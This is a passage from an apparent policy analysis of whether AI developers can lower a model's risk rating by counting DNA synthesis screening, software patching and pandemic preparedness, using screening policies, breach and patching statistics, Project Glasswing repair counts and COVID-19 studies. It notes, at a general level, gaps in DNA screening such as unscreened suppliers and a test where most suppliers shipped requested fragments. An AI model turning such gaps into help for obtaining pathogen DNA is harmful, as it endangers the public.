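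The policy would help against such an attacker if suppliers screened everyone, which they might do because running two systems could cost more than running one. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes for this result, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. He welcomed the policy but considers the minimum length of 50 a weakness. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the 2017 article, objected that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

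### Bills, guidance and standards elsewhere

Congress could extend screening to private customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that the bill covers all suppliers selling to American customers and provides for audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants the two chambers to combine them early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

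The DNA synthesis industry is partly in favor of mandatory screening. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and complains that suppliers that skip screening may win the order. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in an open letter in June 2026, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize the letter. Signing required little of them, but a law would cover suppliers that voluntary contributions from AI companies probably wouldn't reach.

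The table shows which of the main rules bind anyone at the end of November 2026.

| Rule | Form | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. policy NSTM-6 | Condition of funding | Recipients of federal life sciences money, in phases until October 2027 |
| U.S. health department guidance | Advice | Nobody |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills | Nobody unless Congress enacts them |
| British screening guidance | Advice | Nobody |
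| EU biotechnology proposal | Proposed law | Nobody until the EU adopts it |
| ISO 20688-2 | International technical standard | Companies that adopt it or accept it in a contract |

The table leaves out general laws such as export controls, which may give a supplier a legal reason to know what it is shipping even where no law mentions screening. In Britain, the government's science and technology department (DSIT) and RAND Europe have surveyed users of synthetic DNA about how the country's screening policy works in practice. Guidance that people follow can protect more than a law they ignore, but a developer would need the results of such a survey before making that claim.

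Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares U.S. policy with efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules might lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the U.S. market. She also recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards. The market incentive could spread screening faster than a treaty would, but it would not affect companies that sell only in their own region.

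### How cheaper DNA makes old measurements expire

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that advances in biotechnology "may have lowered" some of the material barriers that used to serve as a "passive" biodefense. The materials were expensive and difficult to obtain, which offered some protection even though nobody had designed it to stop terrorists. Its examples of the advances are the falling cost of DNA synthesis, standardized reagent kits, and easy access to ordinary laboratory equipment.

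A passive defense, such as the high price of DNA, has no operator who could report its decline. If a large supplier dropped its screening program, at least its own staff would know, but nobody announces when gradually falling DNA prices let an attacker afford what they couldn't before. A 2015 estimate of how hard it was to get materials might have been accurate then but too reassuring ten years later, even if every supplier had screened just as carefully throughout.

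Falling DNA prices also give companies more reason to stop screening. DiEuliis and colleagues observed that the cost of screening stays roughly constant while the cost of synthesis falls. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 5% to the price of a $100 order and 25% to the price of a $20 one. Rogue Scholar's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), which summarizes a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, describes this as a collective action problem, since companies that skip the checks can undercut those that pay for them. A developer therefore has a specific reason to doubt that old coverage figures still hold.

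Measurements of what attackers can do also go out of date. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment in which people using language models did not write statistically significantly better plans for a biological attack than people using only the internet. In its own later trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. The trials differed in other ways, so the models may not explain the whole change, and a good written plan doesn't show that a supplier would deliver the order. But a developer that still relied on the 2023 result in 2025 would have underestimated how well prepared an attacker might be when dealing with a supplier.

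Some published figures are undated. NTI's page with the one-in-five estimate also states that no national government legally requires screening, but it doesn't show when that was last checked. A developer that cites a screening figure should give the year it was measured, which may be long before the year it was published. For the IGSC's 80%, a developer can say only that the estimate dates from 2017 or earlier.

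### What a developer could claim now

At the end of November 2026, a developer that wanted to count this defense could support only a wide range for the share of attempts that screening stops. The low end is 0%, because an attacker who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen will get the material. Screening would stop 80% of attempts if the IGSC figure still holds, attackers choose suppliers in proportion to market share, and members never make a mistake. No evidence shows that members perform perfectly, and the MIT exercise is strong evidence that they don't. A ceiling of 50% is more reasonable, since most of the suppliers that the researchers approached shipped the fragments. That ceiling is a judgment, because the exercise didn't weight suppliers by size and is now about two years old.

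In the invented chain from the first section, where public health measures stop one release in five, this range would put the yearly risk between 0.8% and 1.6%. The chain's 0.5 for obtaining materials is thus the most favorable figure a careful developer could defend. Under a rule that credits only the confirmed minimum, the developer would get no credit for screening and would have to report 1.6%. Expert forecasts of how far mandatory screening would lower the risk can't justify credit now, because they assume a law that doesn't exist yet.

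The developer would also have to attach conditions to the range:

- It applies to people without a specialist's knowledge or professional standing who order the DNA of a known pathogen from a commercial company.
- It excludes older benchtop machines and ways of getting a pathogen that don't involve ordering DNA.
- It assumes that the model does not help users redesign a sequence or mislead a supplier, and the developer has tested this.
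- It expires after a year, or sooner if a new design tool defeats common screening software or a large supplier stops screening.

A claim with these conditions would sound weaker than "80% of the market screens", but outsiders could check each part of it. It would also show what might raise the lower end above zero. The new U.S. policy can't raise it alone, even after October 2027, because an attacker can still buy from a company that sells only to private customers. A law covering every supplier in the American market would remove that option within the country, and NIST's test orders would then show how many dangerous requests still got through. Foreign suppliers and older machines would still limit how far the lower end could rise.

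The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Without the tests, a developer would know that more suppliers were screening but not how often they caught anything.

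## How fast software is patched

Software patching is much better measured than DNA screening because security companies record millions of attacks and repairs and publish new figures every year. But the figures don't justify lowering a model's risk rating by much. In 2025, attackers began using flaws an average of a week before the patches came out, and organizations took longer to install patches than they had in 2024.

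### Patching as a race

Time to exploit is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative when the attack comes first. Time to patch is the number of days until a system's owner installs the patch. Analysts usually give the median, the day by which half of the systems have the patch. The exposure window is the period in which attackers can use a flaw that a system's owner hasn't yet closed.

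Suppose that owners patch half the affected systems within 30 days, half the rest in the next 30 days, and so on. If an exploit (working code that uses the flaw) appears on day 2, about 95% of systems are still unpatched, since 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 0.955. If owners patch twice as fast, about 91% are still unpatched. The table extends this invented example.

| Days to patch half of all systems | Still open if the exploit appears on day 2 | Still open if it appears on day 30 |
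|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 50% |
| 15 | 91% | 25% |
| 7 | 82% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Halving the time it takes to patch software halves the number of systems still vulnerable to an attacker who needs a month, but protects only four more systems in every hundred from one who needs two days. Faster patching therefore justifies little reduction in a model's risk rating until it is nearly as fast as the attacks.

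This reasoning fits an attacker who hits every system at once, for example with a self-spreading program. Criminals who attack their targets one at a time also need the flaw to stay open while they work. In the example, the average system stays open for about 41 days after the exploit appears if owners patch at the slower pace and about 20 days at the faster one, so halving the patch time would spare roughly half of these criminals' victims. A developer that wants credit for patching has to specify which kind of attack it means. A sudden attack on many systems is closer to the catastrophes that company policies cover.

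A time to exploit of minus seven days means that attackers begin exploiting a flaw a week before its patch exists. Even owners who install the patch immediately are exposed for that week.

### What the latest figures cover

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, based on more than 500,000 hours of break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

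The mean can be negative even if attackers first used most flaws after the patch. If they first used nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share of disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

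Verizon's annual breach report pools incidents from many organizations. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Much of its patching data comes from Qualys, a security company. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that Qualys has contributed over four editions.

Both analyses rely on the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used. The table combines the Mandiant estimates, Verizon's figures as SecurityWeek (2026) reported them, and the Qualys data. An "instance" is one flaw on one system.

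| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit (Mandiant) | −1 day | −7 days |
| Median time to full patching (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| CISA-listed flaws that organizations fully patched (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Instances closed before CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |

The Qualys figure for instances closed early is the closest real counterpart to the invented example. About 88% of instances were still open when CISA listed a flaw after confirming attacks on it.

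By Verizon's measure, organizations fully patched only 26% of listed flaws, yet they had closed 65% of instances after 28 days. The figures probably differ because a flaw counts as fully patched only when an organization has fixed every affected machine. If each machine independently has a 9% chance of staying unpatched, the long-run share Qualys found, an organization with 20 affected machines has only a 15% chance of fixing them all (0.91²⁰). Verizon's stricter measure is the better guide when an intruder needs just one unpatched machine to get in.

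In the Qualys data, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, so a developer that tracked only this number would have concluded that patching had not worsened. But the number of instances of listed flaws grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Defenders closed 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaws than in the previous year, but still fell behind. Qualys sells patching tools and has an interest in showing that manual work can't keep up, although its figures show the same trend as Verizon's.

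These measurements are better evidence than the screening evidence because the samples are very large, the same organizations repeat the counts every year, and none of those organizations needs a favorable result to release an AI model. Developers can also see the trend over time, whereas the 80% market share for DNA suppliers is a single unsourced estimate.

The available data are still partial. Mandiant (2026) counts only targeted attacks that its own consultants investigated, which may overrepresent skilled intruders. Verizon's data include only what its contributors notice and share. CISA lists a flaw only after someone detects an attack, so its catalog omits zero-days that remain secret. Rapid7 found that the median time for a flaw to reach the catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5, but this may be partly because CISA worked faster. The Mandiant, Verizon and CISA samples consist mostly of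 ordinary crime and espionage, while a risk rating concerns attacks on the scale of a catastrophe.

Patching can prevent only some break-ins. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of Mandiant's cases and 31% of Verizon's. In other cases, they used stolen passwords, phone calls that tricked employees, or access left over from an earlier intrusion. An attacker who finds a flaw patched may try one of these methods instead.

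On this evidence, a developer could not justify any credit for patching against zero-days. For flaws that CISA later lists, it could perhaps claim that owners had fixed 12% of instances in time. Even these figures predate the most capable cyber models, because the samples end months before Anthropic first gave outsiders a model that it thought could surpass nearly all human experts at finding flaws. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

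### What AI has found and what people have fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let selected companies use that model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic itself also began scanning open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and companies everywhere build on.

As of November 2, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 that went directly to maintainers without the firms checking them first. The projects had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

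Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" as a patch landing after the report, which doesn't show how many people installed it. Counting installations would lower the protected share further. If owners installed these patches as quickly as they closed CISA-listed flaws, 65% would have them after 28 days, and the average system would be protected from about 8% of the reported flaws (0.124 × 0.65). This rough estimate is probably too high, since owners are likely to hurry more over flaws that attackers already use.

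All of those counts come from Anthropic. The security company VulnCheck did its own count, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure for repairs. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, the total number of findings rose by 11,813, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Neither company explains the gap between 217 and 629.

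VulnCheck's count of fixes isn't fully independent, because it uses Anthropic's ledger. Its search of other public records is more independent, and found 442 officially numbered flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. Attackers had used two of them. The others may have been of little use to attackers, or attackers may not have found or used them yet, so the low number is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could run the model.

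VulnCheck also doubts the 94%. The open-source project curl received 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. It rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. These results may not contradict the 94%, because the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers and the 94% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. The 94% also counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Even so, a maintainer who rejects most reports has less time for the rest.

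Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data. Anthropic does publish a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, for each finding in the ledger. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match shows that Anthropic already had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone repaired it.

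Anthropic's partners report a far larger number, at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the real one to be at least five times higher. It counts flaws whether or not they have been repaired, and a flaw remains open to attackers until it is repaired.

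OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, for which it has committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the program's open-source part, also called Patch the Planet, in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. Pull requests are proposed code changes and issues are problem reports, so these figures measure work submitted, and the projects may have accepted little of it. The figures also come from a company that runs the program with OpenAI.

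Repairs go faster when a company owns the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic gives both figures in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and says open-source repairs are slower because they depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

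### Early access for defenders

A developer that gives a model to vetted defenders first is in practice counting society's defenses, even if it leaves them out of its risk rating. It expects the model to do less harm later because defenders will have fixed some of the software flaws the model can find. Early access is an attempt to use the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

Anthropic's May update and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) tied general release of models as capable as Mythos Preview to safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, which Anthropic had not yet developed. They did not require a set number of patches first, which would have explicitly counted society's defenses. Patches made in the meantime would make the release safer, but a lack of them wouldn't stop it.

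In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and, as far as it could disclose them, the flaws fixed. The May update, published on day 45, gave the number of serious open-source flaws patched, 75 of the 530 reported, but not how many had been patched in the partners' own software. Anthropic widened access twice after that, each time to vetted organizations or security professionals.

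| Date | Who received access | Nearest count of open-source repairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Launch partners and over 40 other organizations | A few named examples, among thousands of flaws found |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (May 22) |
| October 6 | Qualifying security teams, in three tiers | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (November 2) |

Coopersmith (2026) preserved the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The November count overstates what projects had fixed by October 6 because it includes four more weeks of work.

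From May 22 to November 2, projects patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or about three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the other 4,458, even if nobody reported another. The backlog is probably less serious than that suggests, because Anthropic may miss some repairs and maintainers may reasonably decline to fix harmless bugs. But in June the company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so repairs would have to speed up a great deal to finish before then.

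Fixing many flaws can also improve safety less than the count suggests. If early access lets defenders close 48% of the flaws a model could find, a system with one such flaw has a 48% chance of being safe. A system with five has about a 2.5% chance (0.48⁵), if the repairs are independent, because an intruder needs only one unfixed flaw. Staged release therefore deserves the most credit for software that has few flaws or whose owners fix nearly all of them.

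A developer could turn the practice into a rule, for example by delaying general release until projects had fixed 80% of the critical flaws reported more than 90 days earlier. The rule would have to prevent the developer from meeting the target by reporting fewer flaws. Slow maintainers could also delay a model that might help everyone else, while competitors released theirs.

OpenAI objects to narrow access on similar grounds, arguing in its April action plan that limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners" misses the central problem, since attackers will use whatever tools exist. By October, Anthropic had also moved toward wider access. Its new tiers range from one for defensive work to one for a small group that tests power grids and flight systems. CNA reports that individual researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply for the defensive tier.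 That criterion rewards finding flaws more directly than fixing them.

### Thresholds that depend on the target

Better defenses can also lower a model's cyber rating because of how the threshold is worded. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for models that, with suitable tools and no step-by-step human help, can build working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" or, given a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

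Suppose that "many" means at least 25 and that a model breaks into 40 of 100 hardened systems in testing, which makes it Critical. Operators then use early access to repair their systems, and a year later the same model breaks into only 10. Under the threshold's wording, the model is no longer Critical, even though it hasn't changed. OpenAI's duties would also relax, since the halt on further development applies only at Critical.

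Whether this is right depends on which systems the testers chose. If all 100 belong to companies that had early access, the second test shows how well those companies are protected, but very little about a water utility without it. The model would be rated less dangerous because of repairs that most of its potential victims never made.

The meaning of "hardened" can also change. As security improves, protections that once marked a system as hardened become ordinary, and testers look for tougher targets. A model could then fall short of Critical even if it can break into every system that counted as hardened when OpenAI wrote the definition. When defenders fall behind, as they did in 2025, more systems become easy to enter, and a model that OpenAI rated High could deserve a higher rating a year later.

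OpenAI could deal with this by testing each model on two sets of hardened systems, one frozen as of a stated date and one current. If a model broke into 40 of the frozen systems and 10 of the current ones, the difference of 30 would be the credit for better defenses, and readers could judge it for themselves.

The frozen set would become less useful over time, because people publish details of old flaws and newer models learn them in training. A later model might then score well by remembering the flaws. Testers would have to either keep some flaws secret, which is hard to justify if real systems still have them, or periodically add new systems and retest the older models on them.

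### If AI speeds up both sides

One argument for counting patching as a defense is that AI also makes defenders faster. OpenAI is confident that advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense through faster patching and smarter detection. Anthropic reports that a Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that many Glasswing partners now use the model to write patches.

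But equal gains on both sides leave the balance unchanged. In the invented example, attackers had an exploit on day 2 and owners took 30 days to patch half of their systems, so 95% were vulnerable when the attack came. If AI makes both twice as fast, the exploit appears on day 1, half of the systems are patched by day 15, and 95% are still vulnerable when the attack comes. Each system stays vulnerable for only half as many days, but if attackers can also break in twice as fast, they reach as many victims.

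Patching therefore earns more credit only if it speeds up by more than attacks do. The 2026 evidence suggests the opposite is happening, because finding flaws has become much cheaper and repairing them hasn't. CIS's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, and notes that the backlog has forced some programs to close. OpenAI itself wrote in June that the number of flaws found was overwhelming defenders.

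A company still has to test a patch before installing it, choose a time when it can interrupt service, and get someone's approval. Abbasi notes that Verizon's researchers wondered whether the Qualys data showed a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that depends on people. Automating these steps could raise the limit, at the risk of a faulty patch shutting down a hospital or a power company. OpenAI's action plan also lists systems past their end of life as an existing weakness, and their vendors may no longer issue patches.

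The longer-term case for defenders is stronger. Once a project fixes a flaw and its users install the patch, attackers can't use that flaw against them, however capable the next model is. Developers can also run a model on new code to find flaws before they ship it. If they remove flaws faster than they create them, attackers will eventually find fewer. Anthropic expects this outcome but calls the present, when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, a period of new risks. A developer deciding whether to release a model today has to rate it against the software people are running now.

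## Public health preparedness

Unlike DNA screening and software patching, public health preparedness acts only after an attack has begun. This is one reason it would get no credit under chemical engineers' rules. It can reduce deaths, but it can reduce the number of attacks only if the prospect of a strong response discourages attackers.

Preparedness is easier to study than DNA screening in one respect, because COVID-19 tested it. Two scoring systems had rated countries' preparedness before the pandemic, so researchers could compare the scores with the deaths that followed.

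### Fewer deaths may still be a catastrophe

Company policies mostly concern disasters above a certain size, such as the thousands of deaths specified in OpenAI's policy. A defense that stops half of all attacks halves the chance of such a disaster, but one that halves the deaths in each attack may barely change it. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 deaths and health agencies prevent 90% of the deaths in every outbreak, an outbreak that would otherwise have killed 100,000 people still kills 10,000 and exceeds the threshold.

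| Outbreak | Chance after a release | Deaths without a response | Deaths with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Medium | 50% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Large | 30% | 5 million | 500,000 |

The response cuts the expected toll from about 1.5 million deaths to about 150,000. Only the small outbreak falls below 1,000 deaths, so the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe falls from 100% to 80%. A developer could correctly credit the response with a 90% reduction if it rates expected deaths, or a 20% reduction if it rates the chance of catastrophe. It would count the response twice if it multiplied the 80% by the average of 150,000 deaths. The result, about 120,000, would be too low because that average already includes the small outbreaks.

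Developers can claim little credit for public health preparedness when an epidemic is large. The average epidemic in Righetti's estimate kills 2.5 million people, so a better response would have to prevent more than 99.6% of those deaths to bring the toll below his cutoff of 10,000.

Speed matters a great deal because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. Suppose 100 people have caught a new virus when a laboratory identifies it, infections double every week, and 1% of infected people die. If nothing slows the spread until a vaccine stops it 14 weeks later, about 1.6 million people catch the virus and 16,000 die. Finding the virus a week earlier, or making the vaccine a week faster, would halve the number of deaths. Reducing deaths below 1,000 would require a gain of five weeks.

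### Who scores preparedness

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is a public ranking of countries. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the research arm of *The Economist*. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the other main system, the joint external evaluation (JEE), in which countries volunteer to be assessed with help from outside experts. The table follows *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020).

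| | GHS Index (2019) | Joint external evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 195 | 96 |
| What it covers | 140 questions in six categories | 19 technical areas |
| Purpose | Comparing countries | Tracking one country's progress |
| Average score out of 100 | 40.2 | 54 |
| Highest score | United States, 83.5 | Canada, 93 |

The index's six categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and how well the government works. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that the scorers rely on public information, so they can miss capacities that a government has never written about. The scorers can also give a country credit for a plan that exists only on paper.

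An overall score is a poor measure of the response to a release, because parts of it measure protections that apply earlier. Biosecurity, laboratory safety and oversight of dangerous research make up 47% of the prevention category, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries. These measures help keep pathogens away from attackers. A developer that used the score to estimate how well a country would contain an outbreak might therefore count protections already included in the materials factor.

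### Early comparisons with COVID-19

If the scores predicted performance, high-scoring countries should have found their first cases sooner and lost fewer people. Haider and colleagues tested both predictions in 2020. By February 20 of that year, 26 other countries had reported cases linked to travel from China. The 13 that the index rated "most prepared" found their first case a median of 26 days after December 31, 2019. The 11 in the middle group took 30 days, and the two in the lowest group took 27. The risk of importing cases by air from China explained most of the variation after the researchers excluded one outlier, Nepal. But they didn't know when the first infected traveler reached each country, so they couldn't separate slow detection from late arrival.

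By July 1, 2020, countries with higher scores had reported somewhat more deaths per million people rather than fewer, with a correlation of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that two measures tend to rise together.) In a model with more variables, the share of people aged 65 or over predicted deaths, but neither score did. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*.

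These studies show that the scores could not have predicted reported deaths in the first months, but not that preparedness fails to save lives. Rich countries have older populations, more international travelers and better systems for counting the dead, all of which make their early figures look worse. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the puzzle was largely an artifact of older populations, earlier outbreaks, misclassified deaths and oversimplified analysis.

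The date of the comparison also mattered. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between preparedness scores and death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. A researcher could therefore have concluded that preparedness was harmful, useless or helpful, depending on the date chosen.

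### After adjusting for age and missing deaths

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows how much the adjustments matter. The table gives the difference in death rates for every 10% on the GHS Index, measured 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Deaths compared | Difference for every 10% on the index | Plausible range |
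|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Including unreported deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Ledesma and colleagues made similar adjustments for 183 countries. They took each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times, and divided them by the number of people who would have died if people in each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 10,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 5,000, has a ratio of 2.

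The index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11) before the age adjustment and a negative one (−0.39) after it. When the researchers also accounted for national income, a country that scored five points higher had a ratio 0.21 lower. If that relation held along the whole scale, a 30-point lead would lower the ratio by 1.26, a large difference given the world average of 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparing before a pandemic reduces deaths.

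The result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research center. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relation disappeared. Many low-scoring countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models, and IHME's figures for these countries are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that IHME is closer to the truth, citing, for example, a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported. But three of the paper's eight authors worked at NTI, which helps run the index. Without better records, an outsider can't determine which estimates are right.

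Studies that adjust for age and missing deaths don't always find that preparedness is protective either. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's estimates, for 177 countries up to September 2021. It analyzed the infection rate and the death rate among infected people separately, and also adjusted for factors such as income, body weight and smoking. Neither rate had a meaningful association with the GHS Index or the JEE. The two studies' results can differ because Ledesma and colleagues counted all excess deaths, including those of people who couldn't get treatment for other illnesses, whereas Bollyky and colleagues tried to isolate deaths from the virus.

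Trust predicted infections much better than the preparedness scores did. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if people in every country had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections. The estimate assumes that trust caused the differences in infection rates, which a comparison of countries can't prove.

A study from July 2026 suggests what the scores may really measure. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores from 2015 to 2024, so they didn't have to guess at missing deaths. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they compared advanced economies only with one another, and emerging economies likewise, the relation was no longer statistically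 significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, so much of the overall pattern came from the gap between rich and poorer countries. (Smaller groups also make a real relation harder to detect, and the poorest countries are mostly missing from the sample.)

In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment category had the strongest correlation with deaths, at −0.59. The health system category had no clear association with deaths once they accounted for income. A high score may therefore reflect good governance more than good pandemic plans.

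The New Zealand public health group PHCC reports that higher preparedness scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in countries that aren't islands, but had no meaningful relation to it in island countries. Several islands could close their borders to the virus, which helped them regardless of the quality of their laboratories.

### What a rating made in 2019 would have credited

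Suppose a developer had rated a model at the end of 2019 and treated each country's index score as its chance of stopping an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe. That conversion is crude, but the index included no better one. In the invented chain, with screening in place, the "release not stopped" factor would be 0.165 for the United States and 0.598 for an average country.

The yearly risk would then be about 0.17% for an attack on the United States and 0.6% for the same attack on the average country. A developer that ignored public health would report 1% for both, so the United States' top score would cut the rating by more than four-fifths.

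During the COVID-19 pandemic, 40 of the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues compared had lower age-adjusted ratios of excess deaths than the United States, though it had scored higher than all of them on preparedness. Australia, Iceland and New Zealand were among the four countries with the lowest ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame the US result on differing controls across states, early rules that slowed access to diagnostic tests, and mixed public messages. The United States had the best inventory of plans and equipment but used it badly, which the score couldn't have captured in advance.

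Ledesma and colleagues call the index an inventory of the resources and plans available in each country, and its creators never meant it as a forecast. That is a fair defense of the index, but it also means developers can't use the index to justify a lower risk rating, because doing so requires a forecast of how well those resources and plans would work.

The example also shows a weakness in counting only the defenses that others have confirmed. An independent team had published the 2019 scores and the method behind them, so a developer could have cited them as outside confirmation. A useful rule would also require evidence that the score predicts how many lives a country saves. That evidence didn't exist in 2019, and since then it has been mixed. Devex's *World dangerously unprepared for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021) reported that the United States came first again in the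 2021 edition.

### Preparedness in 2025 and 2026

The world's average score on the GHS Index hardly changed in the first two years of the pandemic. It was 38.9 in 2021, up 0.1 from 2019 (*Global preparedness*, 2021). The index's researchers also concluded that countries were not prepared to prevent biological catastrophes larger than COVID-19, the events that matter most to an AI developer.

The index's implied 2019 average of 38.8 differs from the 40.2 in the original edition, probably because the researchers revised their method. The top score also fell, from 83.5 in 2019 to 75.9 in 2021. A developer that tied its credit for society's defenses to the index would have had to work out how much of that 7.6-point drop was a real decline and how much came from a change in method.

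More recent evidence covers only part of the world. The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) reports that Africa's average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, with gains in laboratories, disease monitoring, manufacturing and emergency response. The same researchers warn that the world is again neglecting preparedness after the urgency of the pandemic.

To improve the international response, governments also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to WHO, but they left an annex for later negotiation. The annex would set up a system for quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and for giving countries fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Quick sharing would also help against an engineered virus, since vaccine makers need a sample or a sequence before they can start.

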